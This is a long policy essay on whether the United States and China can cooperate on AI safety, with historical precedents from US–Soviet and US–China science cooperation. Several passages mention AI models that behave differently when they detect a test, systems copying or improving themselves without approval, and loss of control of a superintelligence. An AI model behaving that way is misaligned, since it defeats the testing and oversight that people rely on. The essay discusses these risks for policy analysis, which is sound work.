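Disagreement about risk can defeat cooperation even if both governments are sincere. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the same costs and benefits. If instead one government puts c, the cost of the added danger, at 20 and the other puts it at 10, the less worried government will rush, and the more worried one will expect this and rush too. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told a panel in October 2026 that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage. China Daily reported that he cited the two sides' different views of the risks and a lack of the necessary data.

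Many governments also have priorities other than safety. According to the think tank Brookings, international consultations in 2026 drew more than 1,500 submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and resources) first. Most other groups put safety first.

Defenders of cooperation can reply that views of risk change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety from a small group of scientists in the late 2010s to the creation of a national AI safety association. The two sides also don't need to agree on everything to cooperate. At unofficial talks in Beijing in November 2025, American and Chinese experts set out their shared concerns about AI and biosecurity in a joint statement, which the American non-profit NTI published with a Chinese partner.

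Mistrust is a harder problem, because two governments that both prefer restraint may still race if each expects the other to cheat. Inspections could reassure them, but *The Manhattan Trap* explains that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Governments may also suspect that talks are a way to gather intelligence. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, the former American diplomat Jeannette Chu defends talks as "how we get visibility into where China is going" and adds that without them Washington would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little.

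*The Manhattan Trap* replies that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which a rival could see without entering the country. It concedes that this would no longer hold if developers could spread the training across many sites or do it with far less computing power. Some cooperation also needs little trust. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the October panel that technical exchanges, such as those on models that behave differently when they detect a test, could improve safety without binding either side.

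Finally, a government may understand the danger and still prefer to lead. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If they regard domination as no better than extinction, they will build theirs. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that states may regard the loss of sovereignty as even worse than shared destruction. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a one-round game and finds that they sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth.

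In the 10% and 20% example, credible evidence that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision. *Against racing to AGI* adds that deterrence could allow time for such assurances, so a threat against racing might support cooperation. But none of this would persuade leaders who value supremacy for its own sake, or who are confident they can control what they build. They might still accept joint safety work if it did not slow them down.

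### Where cooperation should appear

If this view is right, cooperation should depend more on the subject than on the general state of relations. Rivals would be most willing to work together on dangers from third parties, accidents that could start a war, and rules that each side can check from outside. They would avoid subjects that reveal military secrets or mainly protect one of them. Unofficial talks would continue when relations are bad and supply ideas when governments are ready to use them.

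The view also implies that an alarming incident can lead rivals to cooperate, as the Cuban missile crisis did, even if their wider dispute remains unresolved. A theory based only on rivalry would predict more secrecy after such an incident. The clearest test would be a serious AI accident that harmed both the United States and China. If they still refused to exchange even basic warnings, the shared danger would have mattered much less than this view supposes.

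## The view that cooperation should be limited to trusted partners

Joint safety work could benefit both the United States and China and still be unwise if what one country learned helped it threaten the other. For this reason, some American officials and analysts would share models, test results and unpublished research only with countries they already trust with secrets. Their position allows close work with Britain or Japan, and even a joint declaration with China, since a declaration discloses none of this material.

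### The case for restriction

Safety research that also improves models can have military value, since armies want models that follow instructions reliably. Testing can also reveal ways to improve models. One elicitation technique, telling a model to "think step by step", significantly improved results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions. A Chinese tester who learned an unpublished technique of this kind could use it to build a better model in China.

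Tests can also expose the weaknesses of the country that runs them. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted attack could do to American infrastructure, researchers need detailed knowledge of how that infrastructure works, and in a joint project they would have to share it with their Chinese partners. Even a test that contains no such secrets can help a rival, because engineers building a model for cyberattacks can use the test to measure whether the model is improving.

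Another worry is that a government that is behind in AI may agree to discuss limits mainly so that the leader will postpone new restrictions during the talks. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, accused the Biden administration of delaying export controls to keep Beijing talking, which he called "zombie engagement". He was criticizing China policy in general, but the same thing could happen in talks on AI.

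Promises about AI are also hard to check. A state could agree to limit training and then break the agreement in an undeclared data centre. Supporters of restriction think this would put the United States at a disadvantage, because journalists, courts or Congress would probably expose an American breach, while China faces no comparable scrutiny.

People in both American parties hold some version of this view. Chhabra (2025), a former Biden administration official who works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. Three months earlier, Anthropic had barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, anywhere in the world, from using its models. When the Trump administration moved to loosen chip controls, Jake Sullivan, formerly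 President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*.

In September 2026 the FBI and two other US security agencies warned that Chinese developers were copying capabilities from Claude and GPT through distillation (training one model on another's answers). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) covers the warning and China's denial. If ordinary access is enough for distillation, safety testers would be even better placed to do it, since they may see a model before its release and without its safeguards.

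Most of these people talk about chips rather than safety research, and a government can be strict about either one while being open about the other. Sullivan served in a government that restricted chip sales from October 2022 and also held the Geneva talks on AI with China. Trump eased the chip restrictions in January 2026 while opposing stronger regulation of AI.

It is also unclear how much of a lead the restrictions preserve. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations supported the chip controls in 2023 because he thought it plausible that they would keep China from building frontier AI. He has since told The Wire China that he thinks they have failed. Sullivan and a co-author wrote in January 2026 that the value of the controls depends largely on whether superintelligence is near. A lead of even a year could be decisive if it is, but if it is decades away, China has time to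 develop its own chips, and controls may do little except deprive American companies of their Chinese customers.

Limiting cooperation to trusted partners has fewer drawbacks while Chinese companies publish their models, because American testers can download them without asking the Chinese government. The drawbacks would grow if those companies began keeping their best models to themselves. American officials would then know little about some of the world's most capable systems before their release, and perhaps even afterward.

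### Beijing's opposing case

Chinese officials say that trust is low because the United States cuts China off from chips and organises groups that exclude it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposed the use of technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt supply chains. China has since promoted its own international AI organisation.

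The argument is that a country that cannot buy the best chips has to suspect that a proposed safety rule is another way to hold it back. If the same group of countries writes the safety rules and decides who gets chips, that suspicion becomes hard to dispel. Fudan University describes one such proposal, from an earlier policy essay by Amodei, for a "trusted coalition" of the United States and its allies that would coordinate the governance of AI risks and also tighten chip controls. China would have good reason to see this coalition as an embargo, even if its members saw it mainly as a safety body.

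China's Commerce Ministry also disputes that Chinese companies have done anything unusual. It responded to the American warning about distillation by saying that many AI companies use the technique, and it accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Distillation is common, though developers mostly use it on their own models. The ministry did not address in its response whether a company may use it on a competitor's model without permission.

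The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a system to manage AI security risks. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September 2026 that the two countries should build up dialogue on AI because of "a growing need" for cooperation, ABC News reported.

The record only partly supports Beijing. American chip controls did not prevent China from joining the Bletchley Park declaration a year after they began, or the American and Chinese presidents from agreeing a year later to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The controls may have prevented more demanding agreements, but nobody can say what China would have accepted without them. China also restricts exports, notably of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News that each country wants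 to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint" over it.

### Amodei's essay

Amodei (2026) tried to combine restriction with cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Chinese state media called a "Cold War playbook". He argued that AI had been advancing so fast since the summer that developers had to slow down to let safety work keep up. Otherwise, he predicted, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, endorsed the essay, according to *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (The Straits Times, 2026).

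Earlier in 2026, Amodei had considered a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would continue developing AI and nobody could make them stop. He changed his mind in his September essay, which offered a partial solution of holding China back while American companies slowed down. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he wanted Washington to keep the chip restrictions, withhold chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his belief that such measures would widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

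He might want a wider lead because it would let the United States slow down without China's consent. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and want to devote a year to safety work. If Chinese developers keep going, the Americans will end the year six months behind. With a two-year lead, they would still be a year ahead.

But a wider lead would do little to secure the Chinese cooperation that Amodei also wanted. He was in effect asking China to accept a larger gap and then help slow a race it was losing. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, told Global Times that the position was contradictory. China's Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", even though Amodei does not speak for the government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. That commercial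 interest is a fair reason to examine Amodei's proposals carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

Calling Amodei's plan contradictory is probably too strong. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and Washington still signed arms control treaties with Moscow. But those treaties mostly left the two sides roughly equal, which Amodei's plan would not do.

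Western critics attacked the plan from the opposite direction. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump's view that whoever leads on AI wins. If that is true, even a short pause is reckless, and so is almost any help to a rival.

Lee raised the most practical difficulty. If the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to a modest form of cooperation, a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In a November speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they should "harbor no illusions"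 about their differences. Neither measure requires the United States to sell chips to China or China to slow its AI development.

### What different kinds of safety work give away

The case for restriction depends on the premise that safety cooperation gives away too much. Bucknall and colleagues tested this in April 2025 by rating four areas of technical work against four risks. The first is that the work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, which matters to a state that wants those gains for itself. The work could also help a rival more than the state itself, expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its power grid, or give a hostile partner an opportunity for sabotage or misuse.

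| Area of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

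Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a threshold at which a model becomes too risky to release. They are the most suitable area for cooperation because drafting them mostly means writing down what every party already knows. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese actors who promoted favourable telecommunications standards internationally and then enforced them on foreign companies in China, but they regard this as an exception and note that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

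Verification means checking a claim that a developer has made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The inspector does not need to discover anything new about the model, and the parties can agree in advance on what to check. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its hardware and security, and a partner that helped design the checking system might hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying people to find flaws.

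Research into checking promises about AI is among the safest things for rivals to do together, which partly answers the objection that nobody can check such promises. But the methods are immature. Bucknall and colleagues call work on verifying the use of computing hardware "nascent", and mathematical proofs of safety are far from ready for language models. For now, a sceptic could reasonably support the research and still refuse any limit on AI that depends on it.

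Evaluations vary much more in risk than a single rating suggests. Jointly testing whether models spread falsehoods in different languages would reveal little, but jointly testing their skill at cyberattacks or biology could pass on specialist knowledge. Joint testing may also require access to the model itself. Engineers have built early versions of secure environments that keep test data private, which might eventually let one country test another's model without revealing the test questions.

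Shared infrastructure ranges from testing software to computing clusters. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in general testing software such as Britain's Inspect. A shared cluster is riskier because one partner could use it to develop harmful systems, though the other would be more likely to notice than if that partner worked alone.

The ratings are judgements, not measurements from projects that had leaks. Several of the 22 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, have promoted dialogue between Western and Chinese scientists. More importantly, the ratings predate Mythos and other models skilled at hacking, so "moderate" now looks too low for joint tests of cyberattack skills. The ratings for protocols and verification are less outdated because they do not depend on how capable the models are.

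Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits of cooperation in each area for future work. Protocols might be safe to share partly because they contain little that a country could not work out alone, which would also limit the benefit of sharing them. A common definition of an incident is still useful, since two governments cannot warn each other reliably if they disagree about what deserves a warning.

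### The locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are a harder test of the premise. These locks prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, senior Pentagon official John McNaughton described them in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar locks.

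The United States shared only the basic design of its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. In the early versions, a switch kept the weapon from arming until someone entered a code. Soviet engineers could understand the idea without learning how an American warhead worked, and it would not make their own bombs more powerful. Americans benefited too, because a Soviet officer who launched a weapon without permission would probably have aimed it at them or their allies.

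Washington later refused others the same help. Chinese weapons scientists asked about the locks in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration feared revealing too much about American warheads. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration considered giving the technology to Pakistan, then a partner against al-Qaeda, but decided against it and paid for helicopters, night-vision equipment and training instead. American lawyers worried about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power, and Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

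In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes much of this difference to the technology itself. A government can explain a simple device in a speech. Complex safety technology also involves tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire by working alongside one another. Sharing that knowledge requires long contact and trust between the experts on both sides and carries a greater risk of exposing secrets. By the 1990s, American engineers had built the locks deep into the warhead, so it was hard to explain the locks without also explaining the warhead.

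If the United States had shared safety technology only with trusted partners, it would have told Pakistan about the locks before it told the Soviet Union. Ding's explanation fits better, but it isn't the only one. The Soviet Union already had advanced weapons, so it had little to gain from a basic lock, while China in the 1990s might have learned a good deal about modern warheads. By the end of that decade, accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage had also made helping China politically dangerous.

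### Which AI safety work passes the test

The nuclear example suggests judging a project by what the partner would have to learn to benefit from it. By that standard, shared definitions, incident channels (agreed lines for warning of serious AI incidents) and general advice on sound testing are suitable for cooperation with rivals. China does not need to see an American model to agree on what an alert should contain. An actual alert might reveal something about the model involved, but the government sending it can choose how much to say.

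Security for model weights is probably the closest AI equivalent of a nuclear lock. The United States would benefit if Chinese companies protected a dangerous model from criminals, and Bucknall and colleagues think countries could develop common security standards without disclosing their own defences. As with the early locks, sharing the principles is much safer than sharing the details. However, many Chinese companies publish their weights, and security measures can't keep criminals from getting a model that anyone can download.

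Sharing methods for keeping an advanced system under human control is more contentious. Bucknall and colleagues would allow rivals to share techniques that stop a system from copying or improving itself without approval, provided these reduce the overall danger and reveal nothing sensitive. A sceptic can answer that a rival with better control would dare to use more powerful systems. The disagreement is over whether to worry more that China will lose control of its AI or that it will succeed in using it. Sharing nuclear locks posed less of a dilemma because the locks did not make the bombs more capable.

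Cooperation on tests of whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is also disputed. These tests address dangers from terrorists and criminals, which rivals have a strong shared interest in preventing, but they also contain some of the most sensitive knowledge. Governments might compromise by sharing a conclusion, such as that a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold, while withholding the questions and answers. The recipient would then have to trust the result or repeat the test itself.

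The advocates of restriction are right that unreleased models, unpublished elicitation techniques and details of weak points in national infrastructure should not be shared, at least between the United States and China. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could be acceptable if it is limited to general advice on reliable tests, but not if it covers ways to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities.

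## What happened to American cooperation with the Soviet Union and Russia

Cooperation on AI safety is only a few years old and has been through few crises, whereas American cooperation with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, went through many, from the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to the war in Ukraine. The cases below are a handful out of hundreds of joint projects. People tend to remember the projects that succeeded or ended dramatically, so these cases are weak evidence of how often cooperation survives. They are more useful for understanding how it ends and what sometimes keeps it going.

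### The agreements of 1972 and the Apollo–Soyuz flight

Between 1972 and 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed 11 agreements to cooperate in fields such as space, health, farming and energy. The space agreement led to the Apollo–Soyuz flight of July 1975, in which an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit and the crews visited each other for two days. The flight cost NASA $214 million, plus leftover Apollo equipment worth $100 million, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for the US Congress. A separate agreement on science and technology set up 11 working groups. Carey, in *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, says that a few did respectable work and several others achieved little.

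In 1977 the two governments renewed the space agreement for five years and began planning to link the American Space Shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station. Relations were already worsening, partly over human rights, and by 1978 the White House doubted that another expensive joint mission was in its interest. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States cut cooperation much further. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration let the agreements on space, energy, and science and technology expire. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the administration also broke off talks on extending the transport agreement.

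Less visible cooperation continued. American medical devices flew on a Soviet satellite carrying monkeys in 1983, because scientists had planned the experiment before the space agreement lapsed. Three American instruments travelled on Soviet probes to Venus and Halley's Comet, one inside a West German package and two arranged through Hungary. The agreements on the environment and health stayed in force with a low level of activity, and a White House file in the Reagan Library describes the American agencies involved as "eager to renew cooperation".

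Exchanges between the two countries' academies of sciences never stopped, but they shrank from 167 to 50 person-months a year in each direction. The National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) attributes the decline to budget cuts, so not all of it should be counted as an effect of tension.

The most striking example of cooperation that survived was COSPAS/SARSAT, a system that uses satellites to find ships and aircraft in distress. The United States, Canada, France and the Soviet Union signed its founding memorandum in 1979. The Soviet Union launched the system's first satellite in June 1982, the year the space agreement expired. By April 1985 the system had helped rescuers save about 374 people. After an American satellite failed in June 1984, the system depended entirely on Soviet satellites for months, but the partners still signed a new memorandum that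 October.

The Office of Technology Assessment credits the system's humanitarian purpose, the involvement of several countries, and the design. The Soviet and Western halves were separate systems that could each work alone, and the partners agreed on radio frequencies without exchanging any technology.

The United States let the space agreement lapse to protest against events in Poland, so issue linkage explains its end better than fear of relative gains does. American officials did worry that joint projects would leak military technology, but a 1982 State Department study listed space among four agreements from which the United States gained more than the Soviet Union did. Ending agreements in protest seldom achieves much, and a National Academy of Sciences study found little conclusive evidence that signing or ending scientific agreements had changed another government's policy.

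France faced the same Soviet behaviour but did not sharply interrupt its space projects with Moscow. French officials thought the science and the open line of communication were worth more than a symbolic protest. The crises therefore gave governments a reason to stop cooperating, but governments could still choose to continue.

Cooperation took years to restart. In June 1985 the two governments revived the agriculture agreement, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Revive Farm Accord Frozen Over Afghanistan* describes as suspended since the invasion. Relations had been improving since 1985, but the governments did not sign a new space agreement until 1987 or a new basic science agreement until 1989.

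### Smallpox eradication

Countries in the campaign against smallpox shared vaccine, staff and outbreak reports through the World Health Organization (WHO). According to *40 Years without Smallpox*, the Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936 but remained at risk from cases abroad. In 1959 its delegation proposed a resolution for worldwide eradication. *Smallpox Eradication* explains that little happened for eight years because the WHO received few staff and little money for the work.

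The United States at first opposed the idea of eradicating smallpox. The American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that the country became involved indirectly, after American researchers tested a measles vaccine in what is now Burkina Faso. Henderson led the intensified campaign that the WHO began in 1967. The Soviet Union donated over a billion doses of smallpox vaccine.

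The smallpox campaign continued through the Vietnam War and the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia, and neither superpower withdrew. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and an international commission certified eradication on 9 December 1979. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan about two weeks later. The campaign was over before the downturn that ended the space agreement, so it does not prove that health cooperation can survive anything, though people often cite it as proof.

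Several things probably protected US-Soviet cooperation on smallpox eradication while it lasted. The fieldwork took place mostly in Africa, Asia and South America, and the WHO ran it, so the two governments had no bilateral agreement to renew or cancel. The campaign was also cheap, costing about $300 million from 1967 to 1979, of which international donors paid roughly a third.

Between 1956 and 1959, the American virologist Albert Sabin and Soviet colleagues including Mikhail Chumakov developed an oral polio vaccine and tested it on 10 million Soviet children, according to *Vaccine Diplomacy*. In *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, Hotez (2017) argues that such work could again help restore dialogue between Washington and Moscow. The history supports only the weaker claim that vaccine work can continue during a rivalry, since the polio trials did not prevent the Berlin and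 Cuban crises that soon followed.

The campaign also did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, revealed this after moving to the United States in 1992.

### Securing nuclear weapons after the Soviet collapse

In 1991 Congress created the Nunn–Lugar programme, named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to give former Soviet states money, equipment and expertise to dismantle weapons of mass destruction and guard what remained. The American and Russian presidents signed an "umbrella agreement" for the work in June 1992. RIA Novosti's *Obama Hails Disarmament Pact With Russia* (2012) reports that the programme had deactivated 7,600 nuclear warheads by December 2012. For 2013 the Obama administration requested around $880 million for this and related programmes across the former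 Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

For two decades, political disputes did little to disrupt cooperation, which continued through NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 and Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. Russia Matters notes that successive leaders in both countries supported it, and that George W. Bush doubled its funding after the September 2001 attacks.

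In 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the umbrella agreement on the old terms. The two governments signed a narrower framework on 14 June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired. Work with the Russian defence ministry ended, but the state nuclear company, Rosatom, kept accepting American help to protect nuclear material. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and that December Russian officials told their American counterparts that Rosatom would no longer accept the help, according to Roll Call (2015). Some joint work to remove weapons-usable uranium from other countries continued for a time.

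The larger cut to the Nunn-Lugar programme came in 2013, before the Ukraine crisis. The Arms Control Association attributes it to Russia's economic recovery, nationalist dislike of a donor-recipient arrangement, and pressure on the American budget. By then the programme had done much of its job. Tension over Ukraine ended what remained. In *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, Dvorkin (2015) suggested that, because "crises do not last forever", both countries might one day find the programme's methods useful again.

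### After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested several forms of cooperation at once. Three of them ended up in very different positions.

The Arctic Council brings together the eight states with Arctic territory to study pollution, climate and emergencies at sea. Russia, which has about half the Arctic coastline, was chairing the council when the other seven members, including the United States, suspended their participation on 3 March 2022. In June they resumed some projects without Russia. Russia stayed a member and handed the chair to Norway in 2023, and expert groups that included Russians began meeting online again in 2024. The council was created by a declaration, not a treaty, so its members could stop at once without breaking any legal obligation and return without negotiating a new agreement.

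For decades, Russian institutes helped build and run experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In March 2022 CERN's member states barred new projects with Russia but let existing agreements run until they expired. The main agreement, which by then covered about 500 scientists, expired in November 2024. Some of them moved to institutes in other countries to continue their work. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, which is near Moscow but belongs to several countries. The United States is not a CERN member, so this was mainly a European decision.

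Work on the International Space Station hardly paused. Russian engines keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply most of its electricity. In July 2022 the head of Russia's space agency said Russia would leave after 2024. That September an American astronaut flew to the station on a Russian rocket, and a Russian cosmonaut flew on an American one in October. Russia later agreed to stay until 2028. Science News' *50 years ago, the United States and Soviet Union joined forces* traces this collaboration to Apollo–Soyuz.

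Cooperation on the International Space Station seems to have survived mainly because neither the United States nor Russia could safely run the station alone. Russia would also have lost most of its human spaceflight programme by leaving, since it had not yet built a replacement station.

### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The two countries exchanged data and carried out more than 300 inspections of each other's bases. The treaty stayed in force after Russia annexed Crimea, but inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, though it promised to respect the limits.

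New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to avoid drastic steps for six months while they talked. When the six months ended in August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Коммерсантъ, 2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

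On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a "peace declaration", whose full text is in The National's *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026). They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they announced no arms control talks, and Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and was not binding.

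Hostility over Ukraine ended Russia's participation in the treaty's checks, but it does not fully explain why the limits lapsed. By 2026 Trump and Putin were becoming closer. The main obstacle was that the United States wanted to include China, which refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. In 2023 Russia said it would keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, so a simple warning arrangement continued after more demanding checks had stopped.

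### Which features went with survival

The table lists these outcomes alongside four features that might explain them. The entries are rough judgements, and others could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Case | Each side needed the other | Little publicity | Binding agreement | Staff knew each other well | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space missions after Apollo–Soyuz | No | No | Yes | Yes | Abandoned by 1982 |
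| COSPAS/SARSAT | No | Yes | No | Partly | Survived |
| Smallpox eradication | No | Mostly | No | Partly | Completed in 1979 |
| Nunn–Lugar in Russia | At first | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly ended 2013–2014 |
| Arctic Council | No | Yes | No | Yes | Paused, then partly resumed |
| Russian institutes at CERN | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly ended in 2024 |
| International Space Station | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Survived |
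| New START | No | No | Yes | Yes | Expired in 2026 |

Physical interdependence is the most plausible explanation for why cooperation on the space station survived, but it doesn't always preserve cooperation. ExoMars, a European rover, was due to leave for Mars on a Russian rocket in September 2022 and land on a Russian platform the following June. The European Space Agency suspended the project in March 2022, even though this delayed the rover by years. The two projects may have fared differently because the rover could wait safely on the ground, while the station had people on board. Cooperation can also last without interdependence. COSPAS/SARSAT may have lasted partly because neither side had to rely on the other, so there was little to gain by threatening to leave.

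Low publicity helped joint projects survive in the early 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the symbolic risks and benefits of a joint project grow with its visibility, which makes a famous project a more attractive target for protest. Politicians could cancel another televised docking to make a point, but few voters would have noticed the end of a bone-density study. The space station is an exception, since it has survived despite being perhaps the best-known joint project in the world. Low publicity also failed to save the last of the Nunn–Lugar program.

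Binding agreements seem to affect when cooperation ends more than whether it ends. The American space agreement, the Nunn–Lugar umbrella agreement, the CERN agreement and New START all ended when they came up for renewal or reached their final date. Letting an agreement lapse is easier than breaking it, because a government only has to do nothing. CERN's experiments had more than two years to replace their Russian partners because the agreement remained in force. Being legally binding did less to prolong cooperation under New START, since Russia stopped taking part three years before the treaty expired.

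Personal ties did not prevent the cuts. American and Russian specialists had guarded nuclear material together for about 20 years when the work stopped, and physicists at CERN had worked together for even longer. Such ties may matter more for restoring cooperation. The academies kept some exchanges going throughout the early 1980s, and in 1985 the American side decided to rebuild a broad programme, before the governments had replaced their lapsed agreements on space and science.

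Working through an international body may also help, as it did with smallpox and with the institute near Moscow that CERN kept as a partner. It lets a government continue cooperating without appearing to reward its rival. This was harder in the Arctic Council because Russia was chairing the meetings.

There are too few cases, with too many differences between them, to tell how much each feature contributed. Most of the work that stopped was technical too, so the common claim that technical cooperation survives because it is technical is too strong.

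### How closely the cases resemble AI safety

A channel for warning of AI incidents would most resemble COSPAS/SARSAT and the missile launch notifications. In each case, both sides can keep their own systems and exchange a short message in an agreed form. Unlike a ship's distress signal, however, a warning that a company has lost control of a model could embarrass a government and reveal what the model can do. COSPAS/SARSAT also proved useful within months, while an AI channel might go unused for years.

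AI safety has no close equivalent of the space station. American and Chinese developers can run their models without each other's help. The two countries depend on each other for chips and rare earths, but both governments are trying to reduce that dependence, and neither supply chain is meant to make AI safer.

Helping a rival protect dangerous model weights would resemble the Nunn–Lugar program. Nunn–Lugar worked while Russia was poor and Americans feared that terrorists would obtain its weapons. China is unlikely to accept such help, because it can pay for its own security and would probably suspect American engineers of spying. A more equal exchange of security principles would avoid Russia's complaint that it was treated as a recipient.

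CERN and the academies are a better comparison for university research on AI safety. They suggest that such work can continue on a smaller scale after official relations fail, provided that governments do not forbid it and somebody keeps funding it. However, particle physics has little immediate military use, so governments may be less willing to allow joint research on frontier models.

Smallpox resembles the dangers AI could pose to every country, such as an engineered pandemic. But health workers could count smallpox cases and tell when they had eradicated the disease, and giving vaccine to a rival country did not make that country stronger. AI safety has no such end point, and some of its methods also make models more useful, so sharing them could strengthen a rival.

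New START is the closest precedent for a binding limit on frontier models. An AI treaty would be harder to verify, though, because inspectors can count missiles but not copies of a model. China has refused to join nuclear reductions while its arsenal is smaller, which suggests that it would also resist AI limits that preserved an American lead.

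## What happened to scientific cooperation between the United States and China

The United States and China began cooperating on science partly because of tension with the Soviet Union. In January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations, President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes the agreement as part of an American strategy to counter Soviet influence by building ties with China.

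The U.S.-China science and technology agreement sets the terms on which government agencies work together, such as who pays and who owns the results, but does not require any particular project. About 40 sub-agreements cover subjects from farming to nuclear fusion. The agreement expires every five years unless both governments renew it. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits the cooperation with helping to prevent millions of birth defects and improving the seasonal flu vaccine.

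Neither side was fully satisfied with the agreement. China reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan. American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents from joint projects that had brought the United States no commercial benefit. Critics in Washington concluded that China was gaining more from the agreement. The theory of relative gains predicts this complaint from a country whose lead is shrinking.

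### The weapons laboratories and NASA

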